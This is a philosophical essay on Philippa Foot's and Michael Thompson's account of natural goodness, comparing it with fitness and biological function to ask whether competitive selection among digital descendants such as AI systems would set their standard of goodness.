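# Natural Goodness and Competitive Selection: Foot, Thompson and the Norms of Digital Descendants

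## How a life form sets a standard of goodness

Digital descendants are uploaded human minds, AI systems and their successors that persist and multiply as software. Suppose competition determines what they are like, because variants that gain more resources or copies than their rivals come to make up the population. Does competition then also determine what is good in them?

Philippa Foot (1920–2010), a British philosopher who taught at Oxford and at the University of California, Los Angeles, argued in her book *Natural Goodness* (2001) that a living thing is good or defective by the standard of its life form. A life form is the kind of living thing an individual is, understood as a way of living that its parts and activities serve. An oak with weak roots is a defective oak. Foot thought a person without justice or courage is defective in the same sense, though the defect lies in the will.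 Philosophers call this position Aristotelian naturalism. Its account of life forms comes largely from Michael Thompson, who was Foot's student in Los Angeles and went on to teach at Pittsburgh. The position seems at first to imply that whatever process shapes a life form also sets its standard of goodness. Whether it does imply this depends on how a life form yields a standard, which is less obvious than the oak example suggests.

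### "Good" needs a noun

Foot builds on a point about grammar that the British logician Peter Geach made in *Good and Evil* (1956). Geach called adjectives like "red" predicative, because "this is a red car" splits into "this is red" and "this is a car". He called adjectives like "big" attributive, because "this is a big flea" does not split in the same way. If it did, we would have to conclude that a big flea is a big animal. Geach held that "good" is always attributive. If you can see that a distant object is red, and a colour-blind friend with sharper eyes can see that it is a car, then together you know that it is a red car. Two people could not learn that something is a good car by combining their information in this way.

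What counts as good depends on the kind of thing being judged, but this doesn't make "good" hopelessly ambiguous or a mere expression of the speaker's approval. Geach compares "good" with "the square of". There is no single number by which you always multiply to get a square, yet once you have the number, its square is determinate. Similarly, once we know that we are talking about a knife or a stomach, what makes it a good one no longer depends on anybody's taste. But someone who has no idea what hygrometers are for does not really understand "good hygrometer". As Nieswandt (2018) points out in *Peter Geach's Ethics*, Geach uses this observation against both philosophers who treat goodness as a special non-natural property and those who treat moral judgments as expressions of attitude.

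Not everyone accepts that "good" and "bad" always work like this. A nuclear missile can be an excellent missile and still be a bad thing, even an evil one, and here "bad" does not seem to depend on the noun "missile". Anyone who wants to call a whole life form bad will want to keep this use of the word. Geach admitted that the step from "man" to "good man" is much harder than the step from "knife" to "good knife". People don't have a use in the sense that knives do. Foot and Thompson try to get from "man" to "good man" by appealing to the human life form.

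### Natural-historical judgments

Thompson (1995), in *The Representation of Life*, starts from nature documentaries. The film shows one family of bobcats, with three cubs, in one particular spring. The narrator says that the female bobcat bears two to four cubs when the snow melts and nurses them for several weeks. If the cubs die of distemper, the film-maker can honestly use another family for the summer scenes, because the narration describes the bobcat as a kind of animal rather than that family.

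Thompson calls such statements natural-historical judgments, or Aristotelian categoricals. Their standard form is "the S is (or has, or does) F", as in "the domestic cat has four legs" or "the yellow finch breeds in spring". They can include an order in time, such as spring before summer or infancy before maturity, but they are timeless in that they contain no "now" or "last year". The connected set of all true natural-historical judgments about one life form is its natural history.

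A general statement about a life form can be true without holding for every member. We still accept the sentence "Human beings shed their milk teeth" even though some people keep a few and others lose theirs in street fights. In *The Grammar of Goodness* (Voorhoeve, 2009), Foot gives another example, which she traced back through Thompson to the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. We say that humans have 32 teeth, although very few do.

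A general statement about a life form doesn't mean that most of its members fit the description. In *Apprehending Human Form* (2004), Thompson imagines a jellyfish expert who explores a remote reef and finds a tiny specimen with short tentacles, an unusual number of mouths and a thin bell that covers the rest of it like an umbrella. The expert takes it for a deformed cross jelly, a familiar species, and wonders whether pollution is the cause. But the reef is full of them, as is another reef many miles to the south. The expert names a new species, the umbrella jelly, and starts a monograph. In it, the expert writes that the egg becomes a polyp, the polyp becomes a medusa (the mature stage), and the medusa has 144 tentacles and lays hundreds of eggs.

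The population has stayed more or less level for generations, so nearly all of those eggs must have come to nothing. If each adult lays 500 eggs, for example, one is enough to replace it. Thompson remarks that if even a sizeable share of the eggs had done what "the egg" does, the seas would have filled with jelly within a few generations. "The egg develops into a polyp" describes what happens to a tiny minority of eggs, yet it is still the right thing to write in the monograph, so the judgment doesn't depend on what happens to the average egg or to most eggs.

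Judgments about a life form also combine differently from claims about majorities. From "the S is F" and "the S is G" we may conclude that the S is both F and G. But if 60 per cent of a population has one trait and 60 per cent has another, as few as 20 per cent may have both. As Thompson puts it, "Nobody's perfect", since combining enough judgments about a life form gives a true description of it that fits no member, living or dead.

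Thompson also rejects the remaining reading, "other things equal", which is probably the one most people would choose. On this reading, every bobcat breeds in spring unless something interferes, or as long as conditions are normal. Thompson objects that we can't say what counts as interference without using the natural history we were trying to explain. Bobcat cubs wither if left alone and grow if their mother nurses them, but we can't tell which of these is the interference unless we already know how bobcats live. A caterpillar sets off by itself and starts eating, and a bobcat cub does not, but that is more natural history. Appealing to normal conditions doesn't help either. When we say that water is a liquid, we assume conditions that are normal for us, such as room temperature, and these are not facts about water. The altitude at which bobcats live and the hormone that triggers their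 breeding, however, are facts about bobcats, so a description of a life form includes its environment.

Thompson also rejects the suggestion that these judgments are disguised norms. The logician Gottlob Frege once glossed "the horse is a four-legged animal" as a claim about all properly constituted horses. But "properly constituted" can only mean "as a horse should be, considering that it is a horse", which reintroduces the link between kind and trait that needed explaining. Thompson instead starts with a description of how the S lives and derives the standard from it.

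### The inference to defect

It comes out by a rule that Thompson himself calls simple-minded:

- The S is F.
- This S is not F.
- So this S is defective in that respect.

The nine-banded armadillo has four legs and this one has three, so it is missing a leg. Lockhart and Lott (2024), in *Are life forms real?*, add that this judgment would hold even if widespread injury or disease left most living armadillos with three legs, in which case the majority would be defective. A judgment of oddness, by contrast, depends on the majority: most As are F, this A is not, so this A is odd. Thompson says the habits of the majority don't have much to do with this individual, but its life form has "everything" to do with it, since we already relied on the life form to say what the individual was doing.

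Whether an animal is defective depends on the life form it is judged under. The first umbrella jelly was woefully deformed as a cross jelly but quite sound as an umbrella jelly, apart perhaps from a few broken tentacles. The animal had not changed; the expert had only placed it under a different life form. The worry about competition arises from this dependence, because if selection can replace one life form with another, it can turn a defect into a sound condition without altering any body.

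The armadillo example supports the opposite conclusion, since a trait does not become part of the standard by becoming common. The clearest effect of competitive selection is to make traits common, but Thompson offers little help in deciding whether it also changes the life form. He allows that we can describe changes in what is true of a kind, but he deliberately leaves puzzles about tracking a species through massive change over geological time to an empirical refinement of the concept.

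### Why seeing something as alive already involves its life form

Lockhart and Lott set out a three-step argument from vital processes to show why we need life forms. It responds to a sceptic who might wonder whether we could describe an individual animal, with its cells and its chemistry, without referring to its kind.

1. To see a thing as alive is to see it as the subject of vital processes such as digesting, growing or reproducing.
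2. A physical and chemical description of what is happening does not settle which vital process it is. That depends on the kind of living thing in which it happens.
3. So to see a thing as alive is to see it as a member of some life form.

The second step carries the weight, and the standard example is cell division. When a bacterium divides, there are two bacteria where there was one, and that is reproduction. When a cell in a human body divides, the body grows or maintains itself, and human reproduction is another matter. Staring harder at the dividing cell will not reveal the difference. (Thompson speaks of mitosis in bacteria. Strictly, bacteria split by a simpler process, and the amoeba, which he also uses, is the safer example. The argument doesn't depend on it.)

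*The Representation of Life* uses a thought experiment to argue that DNA does not settle whether a cell is an organism or just tissue. Laboratories keep certain human cells multiplying in flasks for years. Suppose a cell exactly like these appears by accident in a lake whose water matches the laboratory's solution, and starts to divide. In time the lake holds a species of one-celled creatures, and each division is an act of reproduction. The flask holds only human tissue, yet no test could tell its cells from those in the lake. A process can also differ from what it appears to be. Thompson describes a shark that lives on plankton, which it filters through structures on its sides. It also chases and swallows small fish, but this is not eating, because it only spews out the remains later to frighten predators.

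Thompson applies the argument to a creature that lightning assembles out of swamp muck, matching him particle for particle, and concludes that it would not be alive. It would have no arms, because nothing would settle whether the things at its sides were sound arms or mutilated wings. Many readers will find this hard to believe and will want to weaken the argument's second step to a claim about how we describe things. Tim Lewens, a philosopher of biology, has tried roughly this approach. He suggests that perhaps we cannot help thinking of organisms in terms of life forms, but it doesn't follow that there are any; we may be projecting them. He also asks what makes one natural-historical judgment true and a competing one false.

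Lockhart and Lott answer that biologists also use this form of thought, even in their most technical work, and that its content comes from observation, such as counting an umbrella jelly's tentacles. This seems right for a stable species, where Lewens's second question matters little in practice because enough observation will usually settle which description fits. But in a population that selection is altering quickly, two observers could agree on every fact about the individuals and still disagree about how "the" S lives.

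### Which traits count

As it stands, Thompson's rule implies too many defects. The blue tit has a round blue patch on its head, so by the rule a tit without one is defective. Foot disagreed, and she restricted the judgments that can ground an evaluation to those about what plays a part in the life cycle. In plants and non-human animals, this means whatever bears, directly or indirectly, on self-maintenance (defence, getting food) or on reproduction. On this view, a drab male peacock is defective because he needs a bright tail to win a mate, whereas a tit without its patch is only unusual.

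Foot told Voorhoeve that the patch has no such role "as far as I know". The hedge is sensible because an ornithologist could prove her wrong, and the verdict on patchless tits would then change. Field work has to settle whether the patch has the role that the restriction requires. Lockhart and Lott suspect that facts like the one about the patch do not belong in a natural history at all, in which case Thompson's rule could stay as it is, but they doubt that this matters much.

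Whether a trait is good depends on the part it generally plays. In Levy's (2009) example, a slow deer is defective even on the day when a swift one runs into a trap. Playing a part in reproduction is also different from raising fitness, which is the expected number of copies or offspring that a variant leaves compared with its rivals. Thompson holds that statements of purpose in natural history ("it has blossoms of this type in order to attract insects") describe how the elements of a present way of living fit together, not past selection.

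Following Anscombe, Foot uses the term "Aristotelian necessity" for something without which a good cannot come about, and she applies it to what the members of a life form need in order to live well in their characteristic way. Owls need good night vision, and deer need to be swift. Lott argues in *Foot's Grammar of Goodness* that three uses of "good" depend on one another. What is good *for* an owl is what furthers or constitutes the good *of* the owl, and the good of the owl is the exercise of the well-formed capacities that make it good *as* an owl. Living well is therefore not a separate quantity, like lifespan or number of young, that we could measure first and then use to rank traits.

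### From stings to promises

Geach wrote in *The Virtues* (1977) that human beings need virtues as bees need stings. Bees need stings even though a bee may die from using one. The comparison separates what a kind needs from what benefits one member of it on one occasion. It also shows that the good in question need not be the individual's own. Levy takes the same lesson from Foot's honeybee. Foot gives the further example of a wolf that eats with the pack but takes no part in the hunt, and is therefore defective even if it is healthy.

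Foot's human example is promising, which she took from Anscombe. People often need others to do things later that neither force nor affection will secure. A promise lets one person bind another's will with words. The practice works only if people generally treat having promised as a reason to act, and a great deal of human good depends on it. So fidelity to promises is an Aristotelian necessity for human beings, and a person who disregards promises has a defect, in this case of the will, whether or not a particular breach hurts anyone. As with the deer, we do not add up the results case by case, which is one reason Foot's view is not a form of utilitarianism. She also did not think that promises always bind. An unexpected chance to do something one has longed to do for years can outweigh a trivial promise.

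Foot explains temperance in the same way. She told Voorhoeve that animals with a taste for alcohol and a free supply would probably drink themselves to death, whereas human beings can know what drink does to them and hold back. Human beings need temperance as a deer needs speed, and she saw no point between the two cases at which the grammar of "good" changes. On her view, moral goodness is therefore the part of natural goodness that concerns the will and practical reason, which is the capacity to act on considerations that one takes to count for or against acting. Thompson divides Foot's theory into three levels and places the traditional list of virtues at the third, as a claim about human beings in particular.

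### What reason changes

The obvious weakness in the analogy with deer is that deer don't ask whether they ought to run. Rosalind Hursthouse, whose *On Virtue Ethics* (1999) is the fullest development of Foot's approach, deals with this by building up the structure of evaluation step by step, from plants to people. Settegast reconstructs these steps in *Good Reasons and Natural Ends*. At each step, we judge certain aspects of the individual by how well they serve certain ends.

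| Living thing | Aspects we judge | Ends we judge them by |
|---|---|---|
| Plants | Parts; vegetative processes such as growth | Individual survival; continuance of the species |
| Animals that feel and act | The same, with behaviour; feelings and desires | The same, with characteristic enjoyment and freedom from pain |
| Social animals | The same four | The same, with the good functioning of the group |

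Social animals therefore have four aspects and four ends. The ends limit one another. A group functions well only if its life helps the members towards the other three, and a trait that served the continuance of the species while wrecking the group or filling lives with pain would not automatically count as good. We judge an individual's endowment by whether it allows for all four ends together. No single end is the standard, even though two of them, survival and continuance, sound like the concerns of an evolutionary biologist.

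Human beings have a fifth aspect, acting for reasons, but Hursthouse thinks they have no fifth end. Reason changes how the other parts fit together. Most animals have a more or less fixed way of feeding, mating and rearing young that a naturalist can describe. Human ways vary enormously, and people can ask whether to change any of them. Hursthouse concludes that our characteristic way of going on "is a rational way", meaning any way that we can rightly see as good. So when we call someone a good human being, we are evaluating their actions, feelings and desires, which reason can shape, and not the health of their organs.

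Foot spoke of a "sea change" at the same point. Other animals go for the good things they see, she wrote, while "human beings go for what they see as good". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* (2018) explains that an inability to have children is a natural defect in a human being, but choosing not to have them need not be defective, because "human good is not the same as plant or animal good". Foot's last published essay discussed a farm boy from the Sudetenland who let himself be condemned to death rather than serve in the SS. He did badly by any measure of survival, but she thought that he chose rationally and that a theory of rationality which made this look doubtful should be given up.

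The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reads Foot as making practical rationality relative to the species, so human reasoning that ignores what human beings need is bad reasoning. Without this link to the life form, "act as a good human being does" might seem to mean only "act on good reasons", which is uninformative. Hursthouse's four ends also constrain human goodness, since what we can *rightly* see as good has to be judged by them.

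Critics, among them David Copp, David Sobel and Christoph Halbig, ask what authority these ends have over a being that can step back from any arrangement of its life, including the ends themselves. Settegast replies that we don't need to be persuaded to adopt the ends, because they form the background that gives human reasoning about what to do its point. Someone who asks for a reason to care about any of them is already relying on that background. The reply has some force for us, since we already have the ends, but it doesn't guarantee that every reasoning creature would share them. Enjoyment and freedom from pain, for example, enter Hursthouse's ladder only with animals that can feel, so a reasoning being that felt nothing would lack that end.

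## Natural goodness, fitness and biological function

Foot, Hursthouse and Thompson all deny that Foot's theory is evolutionary biology with the word "good" in place of "fit". The two can seem alike because survival and the continuance of the species are both on Hursthouse's list of ends, and natural selection tends to favour traits that promote them. If they were the same, the question about digital descendants would be easy to answer, since whatever won the competition would be good by definition. To understand why all three reject this reading, we have to distinguish fitness, two kinds of biological function, and the part that a trait plays in the life of a kind. Ordinary talk about what a trait is "for" doesn't separate these.

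### Fitness

A variant's fitness depends on its expected number of copies or offspring. To get this number, we multiply each possible number of offspring by its probability and add up the results:

W = (1 × p₁) + (2 × p₂) + (3 × p₃) + …

Here p₁ is the probability of leaving exactly one offspring, p₂ the probability of leaving exactly two, and so on. The fitness of variant A relative to variant B is W(A) divided by W(B). Suppose a plant of variant A has an even chance of leaving four seedlings or none, while a plant of variant B always leaves one. Then W(A) is 2 and W(B) is 1, so A is twice as fit as B, even though about half of the A plants leave no seedlings.

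The formula uses expected offspring because the actual number depends on luck as well as ability. Bloomfield (2021), in *Naturalistic Moral Realism and Evolutionary Biology*, traces this view to Susan Mills and John Beatty, who proposed in 1979 that fitness is a propensity to survive and reproduce. If lightning kills one of two identical twins, the survivor was no fitter than the other. However, nobody can measure the propensity of a single organism, because it lives only once. The philosopher Elliott Sober pointed out that many exact copies of the organism would solve this problem, because we could follow them all and average out the luck. This would be easy with software, though it is hardly practical with animals.

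Since fitness is a comparison, it can change while the organism stays the same. If a blight strikes only variety B, the relative fitness of variety A goes up, though no A plant becomes healthier.

### Two kinds of biological function

A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping is its function. One account explains the difference by the trait's history. A trait's selected-effect function is what it did in the past that explains why selection preserved it. Animals have hearts today because their ancestors' hearts pumped blood, not because they made noise. This account handles malfunction well, since a heart too diseased to pump has the same history as a healthy one and therefore still has the function of pumping. It also implies that a brand-new trait has no function, however useful it is.

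A trait's organisational function is what it does now to keep a self-maintaining system going, whatever its history. The heart, for example, circulates blood that feeds and repairs the body's cells, including the heart's own, so it helps to keep itself in existence. *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions* (Mossio, Saborido and Moreno, 2009) gives the most developed version. On this account, the system's activity must be necessary for its continued existence, as it is for a candle flame. The system must also produce distinct parts that each contribute to maintaining it in a different way, as a cat does and a flame does not.

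The selected-effect account explains why hearts recur across generations, while the organisational account explains why a particular heart continues to exist. In *From Biological Functions to Natural Goodness*, Moosavi argues that biology needs both, since physiologists and neuroscientists who ask about a part's function usually want to know what it is doing now.

### A part in the life of the kind

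Foot's own notion is harder to pin down. The clearest statement of it comes from a critic, Moosavi, in *Natural Goodness without Natural History*. On this reconstruction, a feature F is a natural good in members of a life form S if and only if it meets three conditions:

1. "The S has F" is true as a general statement about the kind.
2. The S has F in order to achieve some other good in its life, and it has some further feature in order to have F.
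3. These facts about purpose do not depend on anyone's having made judgments about the S.

The first condition excludes flukes. Lott imagines a tiger whose facial fur reminds a hunter of his mother, so he doesn't shoot. The fur saves the tiger's life, but tigers don't characteristically have such faces, and the fur plays no part in how tigers live. The second condition excludes even some traits that are common and beneficial. Moosavi describes a breed of sheep that grows so much wool that it overheats unless a farmer shears it. Short wool in summer is common in the breed and good for it, but nothing else about the sheep exists to produce short wool, so an unshorn sheep is badly off without being defective. The third condition excludes machines. A carburettor mixes air and fuel so that the car will move, but the car moves for the sake of people who want to get somewhere.

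The second condition includes the word "good", and Moosavi thinks it has to. If it were enough for one stage of a thing's existence to depend on another, volcanoes would qualify, because magma has to rise before they erupt, and we would have to call a volcano that failed to erupt defective. Because the definition already relies on the word "good", nobody can use it to work out from scratch what is good for tigers. But given that survival is good for them, we can use it to show that speed counts and a lucky face doesn't.

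*Function and Goodness in the Work of Philippa Foot* (Land, 2019) puts this in terms of functions and accidents. A deer that escapes predators by camouflage has survived, but not in the way that deer survive, so its colouring is not a natural good. Land also finds a weakness in this account, since a trait could be widespread in a kind and still contribute to its ends only by accident. A selected-effect theorist would look to the trait's past to settle such a case, but Foot can appeal only to the kind's characteristic life, which is what is in dispute.

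### Why they refuse the Darwinian reading

In *Natural Goodness*, Foot distinguishes a feature's function from an adaptation in the biologist's sense. To call a feature an adaptation is to make a claim about the history of the species, whereas its function, in her sense, is the part it plays in the life that members of the species lead. Hursthouse likewise refuses to evaluate living things by how well they replicate their genes. She lists the continuance of the species as the relevant end, and a gene can spread at the species' expense.

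Thompson takes the separation furthest. In *The Representation of Life* he imagines dissecting a living frog, watching its heart contract and asking what the point is. Someone replies that the heart circulates the blood. The same answer would apply to another frog, because the question was about frogs in general, not these particular contractions. He then contrasts such purposes with intentions. A man may step behind a pillar in order to avoid a professor and run straight into her. But if a kind of plant has blossoms in order to attract insects, it follows that this kind of plant does attract insects. The statement about the plant connects two facts about how it lives, while a statement of intention connects a fact with something that may never happen.

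Thompson thinks it also follows that origins make no difference to natural purpose. If God had created an animal to secure plenty of pink fur along the banks of the Monongahela, that would not make pink fur the purpose of anything in the animal's life. The same applies to natural selection, and Thompson says that statements of natural purpose are "in no sense hypotheses about the past". A creationist and a Darwinian could therefore give the same account of the bobcat's natural purposes.

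But if natural goodness has nothing to do with the functions that biologists study, why believe that it is part of nature? Moosavi presses this point in *Neo-Aristotelian Naturalism and the Evolutionary Objection* against the claim that we can't recognise living things without the concept of a life form. Science might show that we don't need this concept. People find it natural to think that a moving object needs something to keep it moving, and Newton's physics showed that they were wrong. Organic chemistry began as the study of substances from living things, which chemists explained by a vital force, and it is now the study of carbon compounds wherever they come from. Lott and the philosopher John Hacker-Wright reply that evolutionary biology presupposes the concept of a life form. This is the right kind of answer, but Moosavi thinks that someone has to show it from the biology. Evolutionary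 theorists often define evolution as a change in gene frequencies, and it isn't obvious that this definition requires the concept.

### Four test cases

The four notions give different verdicts often enough that a few cases will separate them.

The most instructive case is the t haplotype, a block of linked genes that some house mice carry. Normally each of an animal's two copies of a gene has an even chance of reaching any given offspring. In males, however, the t haplotype impairs all of the carrier's sperm and then protects the ones that contain it, so more than 90 per cent of his pups inherit it. Biologists call this meiotic drive, after the cell division that produces sperm and eggs, although the t haplotype damages the sperm after that division. Many versions of it kill any embryo that inherits two copies, and males that inherit two different versions are sterile.

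The formula for fitness shows how such a gene can spread even though it harms its carriers. Suppose that one copy harmed a male so much that he sired six pups where other males sired ten. At 90 per cent transmission, the t haplotype would reach 5.4 of his pups on average, while an ordinary gene copy in an unaffected male would reach five. The t haplotype would therefore have the advantage among males, even though its carriers left 40 per cent fewer young.

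The example of a trait that is useful now but was never selected for comes from a real goat, which the morphologist E. J. Slijper described in 1942. It was born without forelegs and learned to hop on its hind legs. As it grew, it developed enlarged hind limbs, a curved spine and an unusually large neck, rather like a kangaroo's. It lived for a year before dying in an unrelated accident.

| Case | Fitness | Selected-effect function | Organisational function | Part in the life of the kind |
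|---|---|---|---|---|
| A worker bee's sting | Adds nothing to her own offspring; helps the queen leave more | Defending the colony | None in the bee herself; arguably one in the colony | Yes |
| The t haplotype | High for the gene in males; zero for embryos killed by two copies | Reaching more than half of the offspring | None | No; it damages mice |
| The goat's hopping | Higher than if it could not move | None | Getting the goat to its food | No; goats walk on four legs |
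| A childless human life, by choice | No actual offspring; the expected number is in dispute | None known | None | No defect in the choice |

The bee's sting is a problem for the organisational account because a worker who stings a mammal usually dies, so the sting does not help her maintain herself. Defenders of the account can treat the colony as the self-maintaining system, or they can add a second clause about reproduction. Moosavi mentions a proposal that does the latter, on which a function contributes either to the system's persistence or to its multiplication. Without some such change, wombs and testicles would have no function either, since an animal can maintain itself without using them.

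The t haplotype in mice shows that a selected-effect function need not benefit the organism that has it. The haplotype has persisted because it got into more than its share of pups, so by the definition, doing so is its function. It would be absurd to conclude that a mouse whose sperm are healthy and pass on each gene copy equally often is defective because it lacks the haplotype.

Foot does not count chosen childlessness as a defect, because the demands of work can give a man or woman reason to renounce family life. For human beings, the good of having children has to do with such things as parents' love and ambition for them and the special role of grandparents. These are among the many things people have reason to care about, so having fewer offspring is not enough to make someone defective.

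### How far they overlap

Judgements of natural goodness, fitness and biological function usually agree for plants and non-human animals. Foot takes their ends to be self-maintenance and reproduction, and an organism's expected number of offspring depends on how well it manages both. An owl that can't see in the dark will catch fewer mice and raise fewer young. Owls' night vision also has both a selected-effect function and an organisational one. For most traits of most animals, fitness is good evidence of natural goodness.

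William FitzPatrick, a critic of Foot, argues that the cases where the evidence fails are enough to defeat her account. On his view, the ultimate end of every biological function is to replicate genes, and an organism's welfare matters only when it happens to serve that end. His best-known example is the male elephant seal, which fights other males for exclusive control of the females. The fights cause injuries and sometimes deaths, but selection has favoured the genes behind them because males that fight leave more young.

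Lott replies that the fights may be part of how elephant seals flourish, since reproduction belongs to their good. This seems right, because Foot's notion of living well allows for wounds, and the seal is in much the same position as the bee. FitzPatrick's case of ants that struggle over the sex ratio of their colony is harder, and Moosavi also finds it more compelling. Because of the way ants inherit their chromosomes, a worker whose mother has mated once shares on average three-quarters of her genes with a sister and only a quarter with a brother. The queen is equally related to her sons and daughters. Genes acting in the queen therefore spread most if the colony invests equally in both sexes, while genes acting in the workers spread most if it invests three times as much in females. Evolution explains both sides of the struggle, but the struggle need not increase the reproductive output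 of any individual or of the colony, so Foot has no reason to call success in it a natural good.

FitzPatrick's examples show that gene replication and the flourishing of organisms are different things, and Foot would agree. To reject her notion of function, he also needs the claim that gene replication is the only standard nature supplies.

### Bloomfield's case for fitness

Bloomfield thinks that Foot gave up on biology too easily. Critics have long complained that her naturalism has no connection with the science of living things, and he believes this is because of a mistake she made about fitness. On his reading, she assumed that an organism that never reproduces has zero fitness. If that were true, a flourishing but childless person would refute any attempt to explain flourishing by fitness.

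Bloomfield rebuilds the connection, starting from function. If we can say what a part is for, we can distinguish functioning from malfunctioning, and he takes this distinction to be the source of every "ought", including moral ones. A heart ought to circulate blood, and during a heart attack it fails to do what it ought. The functions of an organism's traits add up to its fitness. Some functions, such as eating, mating, navigating and parenting, belong to whole organisms rather than to their organs, and these solve what Bloomfield calls life problems. A member of a species flourishes if and only if it has developed, to an excellent degree, the propensities for carrying out the characteristic functions that solve its species' characteristic problems in normal circumstances.

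Human beings have to regulate themselves, face danger, deal with one another, and make and carry out plans. Bloomfield matches these problems with temperance, courage, justice and wisdom. We inherit the capacity for these virtues, much as we inherit a capacity for language, and whether it develops depends heavily on upbringing.

Childlessness seems less of a problem if fitness is a propensity to reproduce. Bloomfield imagines an oak in perfect soil, strong and fully able to reproduce, that happens to stand too far from any other oak to do so. It still has a propensity to reproduce, even though it has no offspring. He says the same of a monk, or of someone who gives up family life for science, because what matters is whether they have the capacities needed to be a parent.

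The comparison with the oak doesn't quite work. The oak's isolation is bad luck, like lightning, and the propensity view was designed to discount luck, but a monk's vow is a settled disposition. A person with exactly this character can be expected to have almost no children, and selection would work against any inherited tendency to take such vows. Bloomfield can avoid this only by leaving the choice out of the propensity, and the definition of fitness doesn't require him to do that.

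Bloomfield has another way to avoid this problem. He accepts that sterile worker bees have a fitness of zero, but says they can still flourish if they are excellent at solving the problems characteristic of their species. This brings him back close to Foot and Thompson's view, because flourishing then depends on the functions and problems characteristic of the kind rather than on the individual's fitness.

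The argument then depends mostly on the list of life problems. But driving off rivals is also a problem for whole organisms, and cruelty or deceit may sometimes solve it. Odenbaugh (2014), in *Nothing in Ethics Makes Sense Except in the Light of Evolution?*, argues that human functions based on selection will conflict with our considered moral judgments, even if we include cultural selection. Bloomfield accepts this risk. He holds that whether justice benefits the just is an empirical question, and that if justice turned out to be merely the interest of the stronger, "then so be it".

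He does give a reason for optimism. Leaving descendants requires keeping young alive as well as producing them, and some male birds spend so much effort defending their territory that their chicks starve. Good human parents, he argues, are wise, brave, temperate and just, and if the traits that made someone a good parent diverged far from those that made their own life go well, the species would be heading for extinction. This last step needs more support, because Pacific salmon die after spawning and have not died out. The argument is more persuasive about creatures that raise their young slowly and together, as we do, but it then depends on a fact about our way of life that other products of selection need not share. Software that multiplied by being copied, for example, would have no young to raise.

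### Moosavi's alternatives

Moosavi tries to find natural goodness in biology without tying it to evolutionary history. In a first attempt, Moosavi starts from organisational function and argues that biologists cannot apply this notion unless they already have a conception of what it is for an organism to do well.

One argument draws on the philosopher Justin Garson's observation that a panic attack makes a person afraid of the next one and so more alert to bodily sensations, which they are then more likely to misread. They also avoid the place where it happened, and so lose the chance to find out that it was harmless. Each of these mechanisms helps keep panic disorder going in its own way. The disorder therefore meets both of Mossio and colleagues' conditions, yet doctors regard it as a dysfunction. Moosavi concludes that the self-maintaining system must have a good of its own, so that its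 parts can benefit it.

Moosavi uses Laron syndrome to argue that this good is not just staying alive as securely as possible. The syndrome is an inherited insensitivity to growth hormone that causes very short stature and obesity. People who have it live about as long as others and have a much lower risk of cancer and type 2 diabetes. Medicine still treats their unresponsive receptors as malfunctioning, because growth and development are also part of how human beings live. So "maintaining itself well" means something different for each kind of organism, and Moosavi proposes that Foot's notion of flourishing captures it.

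Thompson's armadillo example counts against the objection that the doctors are only comparing their patients with the average human body, since maimed animals would not be sound even if most of their kind were maimed. But the syndrome also brings neurological and metabolic problems, so the doctors may be judging partly by ordinary harm to the patient. The argument still makes it plausible that physiology relies on a standard of doing well that evolutionary history does not supply, though it is less clear that this standard extends as far as justice. Moosavi accepts that we cannot learn from biology what human flourishing consists in, and leaves that to practical reason.

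The second attempt, Moosavi's, is more radical. It proposes to do without Thompson's "natural history", and it starts from Slijper's two-legged goat. By Thompson's rule, the goat is defective because goats have four legs. Its curved spine counts as a further defect, which Moosavi finds implausible because the goat could not have hopped without it. We could change the general statement to "goats have at least two legs", but then an ordinary goat that lost two legs would not count as defective. We could recognise a sub-kind of two-legged goats, but one animal is not enough to show which features are characteristic and which accidental.

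So Moosavi looks for the standard in the individual. The idea, which comes from the philosopher Denis Walsh, is that a means and its end are connected across a range of possible circumstances. If you go to the market in order to buy sweet lemons, then you would have gone to a different shop if that was where they were, and you would have driven if you had been short of time. If you merely come across the lemons while you are out, none of this is true. An organism's parts show the same kind of pattern when they adjust to changes in a way that keeps some result coming about. On Moosavi's account, a feature is a natural good for an individual if, were the individual to have it, two things would be true:

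1. The feature would be connected in this way with other goods of that same individual, serving one of them as a means and having another as a means to it.
2. The connections would not depend on the good of anything else.

The goat's whole anatomy is organised for moving on two legs, so two legs are good for it. An ordinary goat that has lost two legs in an accident is defective because its body is still organised for four. On this account, a person deaf from birth whose life is organised around a signed language need not have a defect. The account even applies to the creature from the swamp, since the things at its sides work as arms and not as wings.

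This helps anyone who worries about competition. Whether the goat's hop is good for the goat does not depend on whether hopping later spreads among goats, and the remaining members of an old type do not become defective when a new variant takes over the population.

But the account has trouble with severe damage. A tiger with injured eyes is defective in its night vision because other parts of its visual system still work towards seeing in the dark. Moosavi concedes that if all of those parts were missing, night vision would not be a good for that tiger. On this account, the more completely an animal lacks a capacity, the weaker the grounds for calling the lack a defect, which seems backwards. Thompson's account avoids this difficulty because it takes the standard from tigers as a kind rather than from the parts this tiger still has.

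We also can't learn from the pattern of adjustment which results are good. A marble in a bowl returns to the bottom wherever we push it, and nobody thinks it does well by getting there. Moosavi accepts this and, like Foot, requires some prior assumptions about what is good for the organism. These assumptions are easy to make about a goat, because nobody doubts that getting to its food is good for it. They would be much harder to make about a program whose every part worked towards producing more copies of itself. The pattern would be as strong as in any animal, but we would still have to ask whether the copying was good for the program.

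## Evolved vices in human beings

Carrying the t haplotype does not make a mouse better, however fast the haplotype spreads. Several of Foot's critics doubt that she can separate natural goodness from selection as easily for human beings. Selection shaped us too, and it may have given us dispositions to cheat strangers or hate outsiders. If it did, these dispositions seem to have functions in human life, and Foot bases her evaluations on functions.

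For this objection, critics need a vice that benefits the people who have it, or their group. A vice that is merely widespread isn't enough because, as Andreou concedes in *Getting On in a Varied World* (2006), Foot and Thompson would reply that defects can be very common. Andreou points out that sociobiologists have found plausible ways that both maternal love and mothers' killing infants of one sex could aid survival and reproduction. She adds that a species can have several evolved strategies at once. If human mothers have evolved to nurture some infants and neglect those who would bring little benefit for the effort, it isn't clear how a natural history should describe "the" human mother.

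The philosopher Elijah Millgram cites research suggesting that people want high rank too much to allow any kind of justice. Philosophers call this family of objections the Pollyanna problem because Foot seems to assume that human nature is nice. The name comes from the always cheerful heroine of a children's novel.

### Why selection might stop short of virtue

Millum (2006), in *Natural Goodness and Natural Evil*, gives an argument that doesn't depend on any particular nasty trait, starting from Foot's swift deer. Selection tends towards the speed at which the benefits most outweigh the drawbacks. This is below the highest possible speed, because longer legs and less body fat would also have drawbacks, such as smaller reserves of energy. Millum thinks honesty works the same way. A person can be honest with everybody, only with people they trust, or only when a lie would be discovered.

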